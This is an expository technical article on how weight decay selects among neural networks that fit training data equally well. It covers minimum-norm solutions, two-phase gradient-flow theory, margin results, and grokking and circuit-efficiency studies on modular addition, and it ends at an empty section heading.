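# Weight decay as a selector among neural networks that fit the training data equally well

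## Weight decay and the many networks that fit the same data

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks that shrinks each parameter by a small fraction at every training step, in addition to the update computed from the training data. Practitioners have used it for decades, in models ranging from image classifiers to large language models, but researchers still disagree about what it does. The question matters because a large network can fit its training data in many ways that give different outputs on inputs outside that data, and weight decay influences which of them a training run reaches.

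A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are the parameters, or weights, and together they form one long vector w. The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training data lie from the desired ones; a common choice is the sum of the squared differences. The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, and then another:

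w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step usually uses only a small random sample of the training examples, and the procedure is then called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The norm of w, written ‖w‖, is the length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters.

### The update and the penalty

Weight decay puts one extra factor into the update:

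w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The weight-decay coefficient λ controls how strongly the parameters shrink. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, weight decay shrinks every parameter by a thousandth of its value at each step. If the gradient were zero, all the parameters would decay exponentially toward zero, so a parameter stays large only as long as the gradient counteracts the decay.

The same update comes out of a different starting point. Leave the shrinking aside, and run ordinary gradient descent on a loss with a penalty for large parameters, L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². The gradient of ‖w‖² is 2w, so the penalty contributes λw to the gradient, and the step becomes

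w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w).

Under plain gradient descent, shrinking the parameters is equivalent to penalizing their squared norm. The penalty is called L2 regularization, and many people use that name interchangeably with weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two are not equivalent under Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient by the size of its past gradients. They proposed "decoupled" weight decay, which shrinks the parameters directly. Their paper writes the shrinking factor as 1 − λ, with the learning rate absorbed into λ, so values of λ from different papers are not always comparable.

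In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trace the penalty to Tikhonov's 1943 work on ill-posed problems, in which the data do not determine a stable answer. Statisticians know it as ridge regression, after papers by Hoerl and Kennard in 1970. Krogh and Hertz (1991) made an early systematic study of its use in neural networks, *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. Simulations had suggested that decay helps a network on new inputs, and Krogh and Hertz wanted to explain why. They proved that in linear networks, decay removes components of the weight vector that do not affect the network's outputs on the training data, and that a well-chosen λ also limits the damage from random errors in the targets. They then tested decay on NetTalk, the task of turning English spelling into phonemes, with a network of about 8,400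 weights. Decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 test words, though the share of wrong phonemes improved less.

*Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (MacKay, 1991) also gives the penalty a probabilistic interpretation. If one assumes, before seeing any data, that each parameter comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, then the parameters that minimize squared error plus the penalty are also the most probable parameters given the data. This is because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a multiple of w². λ is then the variance of the noise in the targets divided by the variance of the bell curve. Krogh and Hertz derived the same ratio in a different way, as the best value of λ for a linear network. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, by Hinton and van Camp, adds a third interpretation,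 in which the penalty measures the number of bits needed to write down the weights. With a suitable code, that number grows in proportion to the sum of their squares. These interpretations explain what belief the penalty expresses, but not whether that belief is a good one for any particular network.

### Why there are many perfect fits

Each training example imposes one equation on the parameters, since the network's output on that input must equal the target. Each equation normally removes one degree of freedom, so a network with n parameters that fits d training examples, where n > d, should have n − d degrees of freedom left.

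Krogh and Hertz made this count in 1991 and compared the perfect fits of a nonlinear network to a curved rain gutter in the error surface. Cooper (2018) proved the count as a theorem in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. For a network with smooth activation functions, a squared-error loss, n parameters and d target values, the perfect fits, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. The theorem may require an arbitrarily small adjustment of the data first, to rule out coincidences. Cooper also showed that perfect fits exist for a standard class of feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. At a typical point of the surface, the loss curves upward in d directions and is flat, to second order, in the other n − d. A network with 400,000 parameters and 5,000 single-number targets would have 395,000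 flat directions.

This surface is the zero-loss set. The training loss is zero everywhere on it, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one member over another. Some differences between members are harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network computing the same function. The differences that matter are between members that agree on the training data but compute different functions, because those networks give different outputs on some other inputs.

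Classification networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the network grows more confident in correct answers. D'Angelo and colleagues point out that once a network can separate the training examples, this loss approaches its lowest value only as the norm of the parameters goes to infinity. There is therefore no zero-loss set at any finite norm, and weight decay holds the network at a finite norm with a loss slightly above zero. The ambiguity remains because many different parameter settings label every training example correctly.

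### A two-parameter example

The smallest case that shows the effect has two parameters and one training example. The model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example is the input (1, 1) with target 1. The model fits the example perfectly exactly when w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the zero-loss set is a straight line of weight pairs (w₁, w₂), including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2).

For the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², both components of the gradient equal w₁ + w₂ − 1. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them never changes.

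If training starts at (0.9, −0.5), the output on (1, 1) is initially 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. Without decay, gradient descent raises both weights equally until they sum to 1. Each rises by 0.3, so training ends at (1.2, −0.2), where the squared norm is 1.44 + 0.04 = 1.48. The difference between the weights is still 1.4.

With decay, each step also multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ. The gradient still has no effect on their difference, so the difference shrinks by that factor at every step and approaches zero, while the gradient holds the sum close to 1. Both weights converge to 1/(2 + λ), which is 0.4975 for λ = 0.01 and approaches 0.5 as λ goes to zero. That limit, (0.5, 0.5), is the minimum-norm solution, the point on the line with the smallest squared norm, 0.5. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the model fits the training example to within 0.01 after some twenty steps, but the difference between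 the weights takes nearly five thousand steps to fall below 0.01.

| | Final weights | Squared norm | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | (1.2, −0.2) | 1.48 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Vanishing decay | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two models give the same output for the training example but different outputs for most other inputs. For the input (0, 1), their outputs even differ in sign.

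The −0.2 came from the starting point. If training had begun at (0, 0.6), the same data and procedure would have produced (0.2, 0.8). For linear regression in general, *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) shows that gradient descent without decay converges to the perfect fit closest to where it began, and *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that training doesn't change the part of the starting parameters that the data don't constrain. So without decay, the model's behavior on unseen inputs depends on an arbitrary choice of starting point. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small λ brings linear regression to within a distance of order λ of the minimum-norm solution from any starting point. The same book proves that training from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution without decay, as a start at (0, 0) does here, so a low norm at the end of training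 doesn't prove that weight decay produced it.

Weight decay replaces the accident with a rule, which is to choose the perfect fit with the smallest norm. In the example, this gives the two features equal weight. Whether that is right depends on facts that the training example does not contain. If the target is the average of x₁ and x₂, the model with decay is exactly right. If the target is x₁ alone, the correct outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 and 0, and the model with decay misses each by 0.5, while the model without decay misses each by only 0.2.

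The rule is also sensitive to choices that seem unimportant, such as the units of the inputs. If we measure x₁ in units ten times smaller, the same training input becomes (10, 1), and the minimum-norm weights become roughly (0.099, 0.0099). The first feature alone now yields an output of 0.99 and the second alone yields 0.01, whereas each yielded 0.5 before.

Krogh and Hertz argued that, in the linear case, the smallest solution is the best one on average. The intuition is that if the truth is as likely to lean toward one feature as toward the other, assuming no lean gives the smallest error on average. They conceded that no general proof is available for nonlinear networks, but still recommended the smallest solution "at least from a philosophical point of view", as the one Ockham would probably have chosen. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking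 generalization*, later found that SGD often does reach the minimum-norm fit for linear models, but judged minimum norm "not predictive of generalization performance" and only a small part of what explains generalization.

### Grokking, and what is in dispute

Much of the argument about weight decay concerns grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named in *Grokking*. A network that groks reaches perfect accuracy on its training data early, but its accuracy on held-out test data rises only much later. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in the tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol. With half of the table as training data, the network got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until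 step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Training accuracy was almost at its maximum for most of that time, yet the network moved from one way of fitting the data to another that behaves quite differently on unseen inputs. On a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other interventions. But the million-step run used no weight decay, so grokking doesn't require it. Decay toward the network's starting values also helped, though somewhat less than decay toward zero, and Power and colleagues concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same delay in linear regression, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

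Some explanations treat the norm as central, as Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) do in *Omnigrok*. In the simplest version, decay slowly moves a large network along the zero-loss set toward lower norm, as it did with the two-parameter model. Other versions add that general rules need less norm than memorized answers, so decay replaces memorization with rules, or that the lowest-norm network is in some sense the simplest program that fits the data. Skeptics reply that falling norm accompanies generalization but doesn't cause it; D'Angelo and colleagues hold that decay is useful because of how it changes the course of training. Another view is that what low norm favors depends on the architecture.

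These views differ on whether real training runs, which stop after a finite time, reach low-norm solutions, and on whether the norm predicts which rule a network will follow when the data allow several. The remaining question, whether low norm favors particular kinds of goals, is the most speculative. A system's goal here means whatever its behavior consistently brings about across situations, including those absent from training.

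## The view that weight decay moves a fitted network toward its lowest-norm version

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) informally explained grokking as a slow movement along the zero-loss set toward lower norm. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved a version of this idea for a wide class of training losses in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. Musat (2025) independently derived much the same result in *The Geometry of Grokking*.

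### A fast phase and a slow phase

Boursier and colleagues study gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as its steps become very small. With decay, the parameters move at the velocity

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw.

Time t is the number of steps times the learning rate η, so t = 1/λ is reached after 1/(ηλ) steps. The theorem describes the path in the limit as λ goes to zero.

Early in training, the gradient is much larger than the decay term. Boursier and colleagues prove that, up to any fixed time T, the paths with and without decay stay within a distance proportional to λ of each other. The constant grows exponentially with T, so this guarantee holds only up to times of order ln(1/λ). For small λ, that is long enough for the network to come very close to the point where training without decay would have ended.

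There the gradient nearly vanishes, and decay starts to matter. It pushes the parameters along −w, straight toward zero. Part of that push would raise the loss, and the gradient cancels that part as soon as the network has moved slightly off the zero-loss set. The rest of the push points along the set, where the loss is flat and nothing opposes it. The network therefore slides along the set at a speed proportional to λ, and it takes a time of order 1/λ to get anywhere. In the rescaled time s = λt, the limiting motion is

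dw/ds = −P(w)w.

P(w) is the orthogonal projection onto the flat directions at w, which are the directions that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) sends to zero. Since w is the gradient of ½‖w‖², −P(w)w points in the direction along the zero-loss set in which the norm falls fastest. The slow phase is therefore gradient descent on the norm, restricted to that set.

The proof uses Φ(w), the point where training without decay would end if it started from w. Every point on an undecayed training path has the same endpoint, so moving w along that path doesn't change Φ(w). The gradient term therefore drops out of the equation for Φ(w), and only decay changes Φ(w). On the zero-loss set, the derivative of Φ is the projection P. As λ shrinks, w stays closer and closer to Φ(w) throughout the slow phase, so in the limit both obey the same equation.

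The two-parameter model of the previous section, trained on the input (1, 1) with target 1, shows both phases exactly. Its loss curves along the direction (1, 1) and is flat along (1, −1). At (1.2, −0.2), where undecayed training ended, the projection of w onto the flat direction is (0.7, −0.7). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, 0.5), the minimum-norm solution. From the same start as before, (0.9, −0.5), the flow with decay has the solution

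w₁ − w₂ = 1.4 e^(−λt)

w₁ + w₂ = S + (0.4 − S) e^(−(2+λ)t), where S = 1/(1 + λ/2).

For λ = 0.01, the sum approaches its final value about 200 times as fast as the difference does. At t = 3 the weights are roughly (1.18, −0.18), close to where training without decay would end. They are (0.76, 0.24) at t = 100 and (0.502, 0.493) at t = 500. The sum settles at S, slightly below 1, because the loss gradient is zero on the zero-loss set and can balance the decay only when the weights are slightly off that set. With any positive λ, the fit is therefore only nearly perfect.

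Where the weights end depends on the order of the limits. If λ goes to zero at a fixed training time, and training time then goes to infinity, they end at (1.2, −0.2). If training time goes to infinity at each fixed λ, and λ then goes to zero, they end at (0.5, 0.5). Boursier and colleagues attribute grokking to the difference between these endpoints.

They also looked for the two phases in matrix completion, the task of filling in a table from some of its entries. They generated a random 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that every row is a combination of the same three patterns, and trained on about half of its entries. The model was a product of two matrices that could use up to ten patterns, and λ was 0.001. By about t = 1 the model fit the known entries, but it used all ten patterns and predicted the missing entries badly. At about t = 100, seven of the patterns began to fade, and by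 about t = 10,000 the model had recovered the whole matrix.

### Musat's derivation

To derive the slide toward lower norm, Musat uses the fact that gradient flow never increases the sum of the loss and the penalty. Musat writes the penalty as λ‖w‖², twice the size used here, so for a network that starts with zero loss and parameters w(0), the sum starts at λ‖w(0)‖². The training loss can therefore never exceed λ‖w(0)‖². This bound goes to zero as λ does, so the network stays near the zero-loss set when λ is small.

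Near the set, the gradient also points almost straight back at it. Musat proves that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance to the set. The gradient is strong enough to balance the decay only at a distance of order λ, where its component along the set is of order λ². This is negligible next to the decay term, which is of order λ, so decay causes almost all movement along the set.

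Musat illustrates this with linear models that learn addition from one example. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ trains only on 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so its zero-loss set is the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. The third parameter matters because a plane offers many ways to lower the norm, while the zero-loss set of the two-parameter model is a line and offers only one. From (3, 0, 0), a network could first even out two weights, reaching (1.5, 1.5, 0), and raise the third later, but the theory predicts the steepest route, straight to (1, 1, 1). In four runs from different starting points, the model first reached the plane and then moved directly to (1, 1, 1), where it adds any three numbers correctly.

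Musat also derived an equation for the motion of a single layer. Take a two-layer network whose outputs on the training inputs X are σ(XW₁)W₂, where σ is the activation function, and write H = σ(XW₁) for the activations of the hidden units. Musat assumes that the second layer adapts so quickly that it is always the best one for the current first layer. With more hidden units than training examples and a vanishing λ, that is normally the smallest W₂ that fits the targets Y exactly. Its squared norm is the trace of Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y. The norm of the whole network then depends on W₁ alone, and descending it gives

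dW₁/ds = Xᵀ[(AYYᵀAH) ⊙ σ′(XW₁)] − W₁, with A = (HHᵀ)⁻¹,

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The term −W₁ is ordinary decay. The other term changes the hidden activations so that a smaller second layer can fit the targets. This is how a layer can go on learning features when there is no training error left to correct.

Musat tested the equation by using it in place of training on addition modulo 37. The network had 512 hidden units, and 70 percent of the 703 pairs of numbers served as training data. In five runs, test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. Each step advanced s by 0.001, so generalization was complete at about s = 2, on the 1/λ time scale that both proofs predict. The first layer also came to arrange the numbers on circles, as earlier researchers had found in networks that learn modular addition through ordinary training.

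The simulation was built to keep training loss at zero throughout, so a shrinking training error can't explain the improvement. But it shows only that reducing the norm is enough to produce delayed generalization when a formula supplies the second layer. For ordinary training, Musat compared the parameter updates of five networks learning addition modulo 11 with an estimate of the norm-minimizing direction. The two agreed best while the networks were grokking, which supports the theory, though the networks were tiny and the test set had only seven pairs.

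### What the proofs assume

Gradient flow leaves out the finite step size and random sampling of real training. Sampling noise can cause a separate drift along the zero-loss set, which need not lead toward lower norm. The limit of vanishing λ is also an idealization, since the theorem doesn't specify how small λ must be for a particular network.

Both proofs also require a smooth loss, which excludes networks with the popular ReLU activation, max(0, x), because it has a kink at zero. This may be mostly a limitation of the proofs. Boursier and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a simple curve, with λ = 0.001. The network fit the points by about t = 1, and by about t = 100,000 it had drifted to a fit with a much lower norm that followed the curve much better.

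A more serious difficulty is that the zero-loss set itself must be smooth, without singular points where it crosses itself or comes to a tip. Musat proves that for a smooth network and almost every choice of targets, no singular points exist, but targets that follow a simple rule can be among the exceptions. The matrix experiment is such a case. Matrices of size 20 × 20 and rank 3 have only 111 degrees of freedom, so arbitrary values for the 200 known entries would almost never all match one of them. Boursier and colleagues concede that the lowest-norm points can themselves be singular, as low-rank matrices can be in this task. Their theorem covers the slide while it stays among regular points, but not convergence to a singular one, so it does not yet cover the end of the slide in some of the most attractive examples of norm reduction.

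### Classification and the margin

Boursier and colleagues also assume that the weights stay within a bounded region when the network is trained without weight decay. This rules out classifiers that can separate their training examples, because their cross-entropy loss has no minimum at any finite norm. Without decay, their training never reaches an endpoint where a slow phase could begin. Musat's analysis also excludes these classifiers, since it covers only squared error.

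A different result covers cross-entropy loss. It concerns the margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's. With two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, the network can output one score f, whose sign is its answer. Then yf serves as the margin, and the cross-entropy loss on an example becomes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)). Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that for linear models, as the penalty vanishes, the best solution under logistic loss approaches the separator with the largest margin for its norm. A separator's margin is its smallest margin on any training example. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, extended the theorem to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by cᵃ for some fixed a. A ReLU network with a layers and no bias terms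 is homogeneous.

Their argument is easy to follow in outline. Let γ be the smallest training margin after the network has been rescaled to norm 1. At norm ‖w‖ the smallest margin is then γ‖w‖ᵃ. When the norm is large, the example with the smallest margin dominates the loss, so the quantity to minimize is roughly

e^(−γ‖w‖ᵃ) + λ‖w‖².

Suppose a two-layer network, with a = 2, must reduce the first term to e^(−10). If γ is 0.1, it needs a squared norm of 100, but if γ is 0.2, a squared norm of 50 is enough, which halves the penalty. As λ goes to zero, this advantage drives γ at the global minimum to the highest value the architecture allows on the training data. Equivalently, the limit is, up to scale, the lowest-norm network that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This is the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution in regression, with a margin requirement in place of an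 exact fit.

The norm used in the penalty affects which separator is selected. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, studied a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. As they relaxed that limit, the solution approached the separator with the largest margin relative to that sum, which generally differs from the one selected under weight decay's L2 norm.

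Unlike the margin theorems, which describe the best possible solution at each λ, the two-phase theorem describes where training goes. Weight decay is not always necessary for a large margin. In linear logistic regression, gradient descent without it turns the weights toward the maximum-margin direction on almost all separable datasets, even as their norm grows to infinity.

### Where the slide stops

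The projected flow stops wherever w has no component along the flat directions. This is true at the lowest-norm point of the zero-loss set, but it can also be true elsewhere. Boursier and colleagues prove that the endpoints of training approach such points as λ vanishes. If the slow path leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, a point with a lower norm than all its neighbors on the set, then training with a small enough λ ends near that point. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that this point is the global minimum. In linear regression it always is, because the zero-loss set is flat and the norm has only one local minimum on it.

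A two-parameter model with output w₁(x + w₂), trained on the single input x = 1 with target 1, shows the problem. The zero-loss set is w₁(1 + w₂) = 1, a hyperbola with two separate branches. On the branch where w₁ is positive, the lowest-norm point is about (0.72, 0.38), with a squared norm of 0.67. On the other branch it is about (−1.22, −1.82), with a squared norm of 4.80.

Any path between the branches must cross w₁ = 0, where the output is 0 and the loss, half the squared error, is 0.5. At (−1.22, −1.82), the loss plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is only 2.4λ, and gradient flow can't increase that sum. So for any λ below about 0.2, a network at this point can never reach the other branch. It stays on a branch where the norm is far above the global minimum, and it computes a different function. At x = 2, the lowest-norm network on the positive branch outputs 1.72, and the one on the negative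 branch outputs −0.22.

Very wide networks may avoid this problem. Wei and colleagues proved that for two-layer networks of infinite width, a noisy version of gradient descent gets close to the global minimum of the penalized loss in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. The noise amounts to restarting a tiny fraction of the hidden units at every step, which ensures that some units always point in a useful direction. The proof needs a smoother activation than ReLU and doesn't extend to networks of finite width. In practice, "toward its lowest-norm version" has to mean toward a nearby point of locally low norm, unless there is a separate reason to expect the global minimum.

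### Lower norm and better predictions

Boursier and colleagues state explicitly that their result is only about optimization. It makes no assumptions about how the data arose, so it can't imply that the decrease in norm improves predictions on unseen inputs. To connect this decrease with grokking, they add the observation that networks with lower norm often generalize better.

In his simplest experiment, Musat trained the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on the single example 1 + 1 = 2, starting from weights of (−1, 1). Training quickly brought the weights to about (0, 2), and decay then moved them to about (1, 1). Test loss fell during this second stage because Musat tested the model on addition. If the true rule had been "double the second number", which fits the training example equally well, the same change in weights would have made the model's predictions worse.

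Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, accept that weight decay moves a fitted network toward its lowest-norm version, but argue that a suitable norm is "necessary but insufficient" for a transformer to generalize. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. If attention gives almost no weight to a part that matters, later layers of limited sensitivity can't recover the missing information, whatever their norm. Hidajat and colleagues report networks with matched norms that fail to generalize for this reason. Their argument that a suitable norm is necessary is weaker, because it relies on generalization bounds, which normally show that a low norm is sufficient for small error, not that it is required.

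The link is firmer for classification. Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound on the maximum-margin network's error on new inputs from the same source, and the bound shrinks as the margin grows. They also prove an advantage for weak weight decay on a constructed task, in which two of each input's d coordinates determine the label and the rest are random noise. The best two-layer network under a weak penalty can learn this task from a number of examples proportional to d, while a method that keeps its random initial features fixed needs on the order of d² examples. Very wide networks effectively keep their features fixed under some kinds of training without weight decay.

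Low norm helps in this task because four hidden units that respond only to the two informative coordinates give a large margin at a small norm. Fitting the labels through the noise would require a larger norm for the same margin. Movement toward lower norm can explain grokking in other networks only if general rules also require a smaller norm than memorized answers in those networks.

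## The view that general rules cost less norm than memorized answers

Most of the evidence that a general rule needs less norm than a memorized table comes from modular addition. In this task the numbers run from 0 to P − 1 and then wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so with P = 113 the sum of 100 and 20 is 7. The task is useful because researchers can read the general rule out of a trained network's parameters and watch it develop during training.

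### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers as arbitrary symbols and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. Each training step used the full training set, which was 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay shrank each parameter by a thousandth per step. The network soon fit its training data perfectly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 steps.

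The trained network adds by rotating around a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Its middle layers then combine the two inputs through the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score

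cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for all others.

A single frequency would rank the correct answer first, but only by a tiny margin. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the correct answer. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, each used three or four frequencies, which differed from network to network.

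To check this reading, Nanda and colleagues approximated the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which accounted for 95 percent of the logits' variance. When they removed everything except the key frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they kept only the part of the hidden activations that the output layer doesn't convert into these frequencies, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

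### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could measure its growth while test accuracy was still low. They defined "excluded loss" as the training loss after deleting the key frequencies from the logits. Deleting these frequencies disables the circuit but barely harms a memorized table, which is spread over many frequencies. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, and it measures how well the circuit works by itself.

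These measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorization**, up to about step 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting the data without the circuit.
- **Circuit formation**, up to about step 9,400. Training and test loss stay flat, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The answers on the training data increasingly come from the circuit, and the norm declines.
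- **Cleanup**, up to about step 14,000. The norm drops sharply, the remains of the memorized table disappear, and test loss suddenly falls.

The jump in test accuracy therefore comes after the network has built the rule. Until cleanup removes them, the memorized answers interfere with the rule's circuit on unseen inputs.

This network didn't grok without weight decay, though other networks have. Its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit didn't form at all. Weaker decay slowed grokking. Moderate dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the parameters never produced grokking.

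### Why memorization becomes more expensive

Nanda and colleagues suggested that a memorized table becomes more complex as the training set grows while the rule's complexity stays constant, so at some size the rule must become simpler than the table. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, made this idea precise enough to test. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits for the correct answers with a small parameter norm.

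Under cross-entropy loss, a circuit's logits grow until weight decay balances the gain from more confident answers. A more efficient circuit produces larger logits for the same parameter norm, so it is stronger at the balance point.

Varma and colleagues explain grokking with three conditions. The task must allow both a memorizing circuit and a general one, the general circuit must be more efficient, and it must also be slower to learn. The network then memorizes first and later shifts its norm to the general circuit. They tested these conditions in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit. When all three conditions held, test loss fell late. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when they made both tables equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared.

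When the training set gains an example, a network that already gives the right answer can keep the same parameters, but one that doesn't needs more norm to fit it. A general rule already covers every new example, so the norm it requires stays fixed, while memorization requires more norm for nearly every example added. Memorization should therefore need less norm than the rule when the training set is small, and the general circuit should become more efficient once the set is large enough. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two require equal norm the critical dataset size.

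### Two circuits sharing a norm budget

Their mathematical model shows how the two circuits divide the work. Let G be the norm that the general circuit needs to give the correct answer a logit of 1, and let M be the norm that the memorizing circuit needs. If the circuits contribute logits g and m, the penalty is

(λ/2)[(g^(1/κ) G)² + (m^(1/κ) M)²].

The exponent κ describes how fast a circuit's output grows with its parameters. For a ReLU network with no bias terms, κ is the number of layers.

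Both circuits give the same answers on the training data, so the training loss depends only on the sum g + m. For any given sum, the best split is the one with the smallest penalty. If κ is less than 2, moving a little logit from one circuit to the other must leave the penalty unchanged at the best split, which gives

g/m = (M/G)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

If κ is 2 or more, the penalty is lowest when the more efficient circuit produces the entire logit. In both cases λ multiplies the whole penalty, so it affects the total logit but not how it is split between the circuits.

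To illustrate the crossover with invented numbers, suppose that for a logit of 1, memorization requires one unit of squared norm per training example, and the rule requires 1,000 units regardless of the number of examples. With κ = 1.2, the value in the simulation of Varma and colleagues, the exponent is 3.

| Training examples | M/G | Logit from rule : logit from memory | Result on unseen inputs |
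|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5 | 1 : 8 | Memorized table dominates, wrong answers |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 : 1 | Tie |
| 4,000 | 2 | 8 : 1 | Rule dominates, right answers |

With 4,000 examples, a total logit of 9 requires 36,000 units of squared norm when the rule supplies 8 and memorization supplies 1. The rule alone would need about 39,000, and memorization alone about 156,000. The network keeps a little memorization because the first bit of logit from any circuit adds little squared norm when κ is below 2.

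### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers, again mostly with addition modulo 113. They first measured efficiency directly, by comparing the norms at which different networks reached the same logit. To get networks that only memorize, they trained on random labels, which follow no rule. For networks that only use the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the trigonometric circuit accounted for over 95 percent of the logit vector's length. Memorizing networks needed more norm as the training set grew, while networks with the rule needed the same norm at every size.

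This is the most direct evidence for the theory, but it has two weaknesses. Efficiency varied widely between runs, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some general ones. Memorizing random labels may also take more norm than memorizing a real addition table, where a + b always equals b + a, so one stored answer can serve two inputs.

The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until the networks learned the rule, then continued training them on only part of the table. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The drop was sharp and occurred around the size at which the theory predicts that memorization starts to require less norm than the rule. In runs on 390 to 1,494 examples, an intermediate test accuracy of about 70 percent appeared at 800 to 1,000 examples.

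The network lost the general rule without training on new data, a common cause of forgetting in neural networks. It already answered all the remaining training examples correctly, so losing the rule did not fix any training errors. Weight decay explains the change well, because memorizing those examples could produce the same confidence with a smaller weight norm. Ungrokking also occurred on many of nine additional tasks.

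Near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture of them. Its test accuracy would then rise late but stop partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly showed this pattern. One finished at 83 percent test accuracy. Another, trained on 1,532 examples, rose to about 55 percent after eight million steps and stayed there for ten million more. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its test accuracy rose to 100 percent, perhaps because a more efficient version of the rule had emerged during training.

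These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. Semi-grokking was rare, and the theory allows it but doesn't require it. In the model, a mixture of the two circuits lasts only if κ is below 2. If κ is taken literally as the number of layers, it should be larger for a transformer, which passes its input through several weight matrices, and one circuit should then take over completely. The model also adds the squared norms of the two circuits as if they shared no parameters, but real circuits may share some.

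The critical size also depends on where training begins. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70 percent test accuracy, but networks that started with the rule reached the same accuracy with less than half as many examples. The starting point wouldn't matter if every run found the best compromise between loss and norm. Varma and colleagues found that, on small datasets, networks that started with the rule reached lower training loss than those that started at random. They concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

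*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents ungrokking and semi-grokking as predictions that experiments confirmed, but those experiments used very small transformers on tasks with one exact rule. Varma and colleagues expect large models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, so training may not come down to a choice between memorization and a single rule. Efficiency, as they use the term, is also harder to define in such models, because no single circuit fits all the training data.

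### Does the critical size depend on λ?

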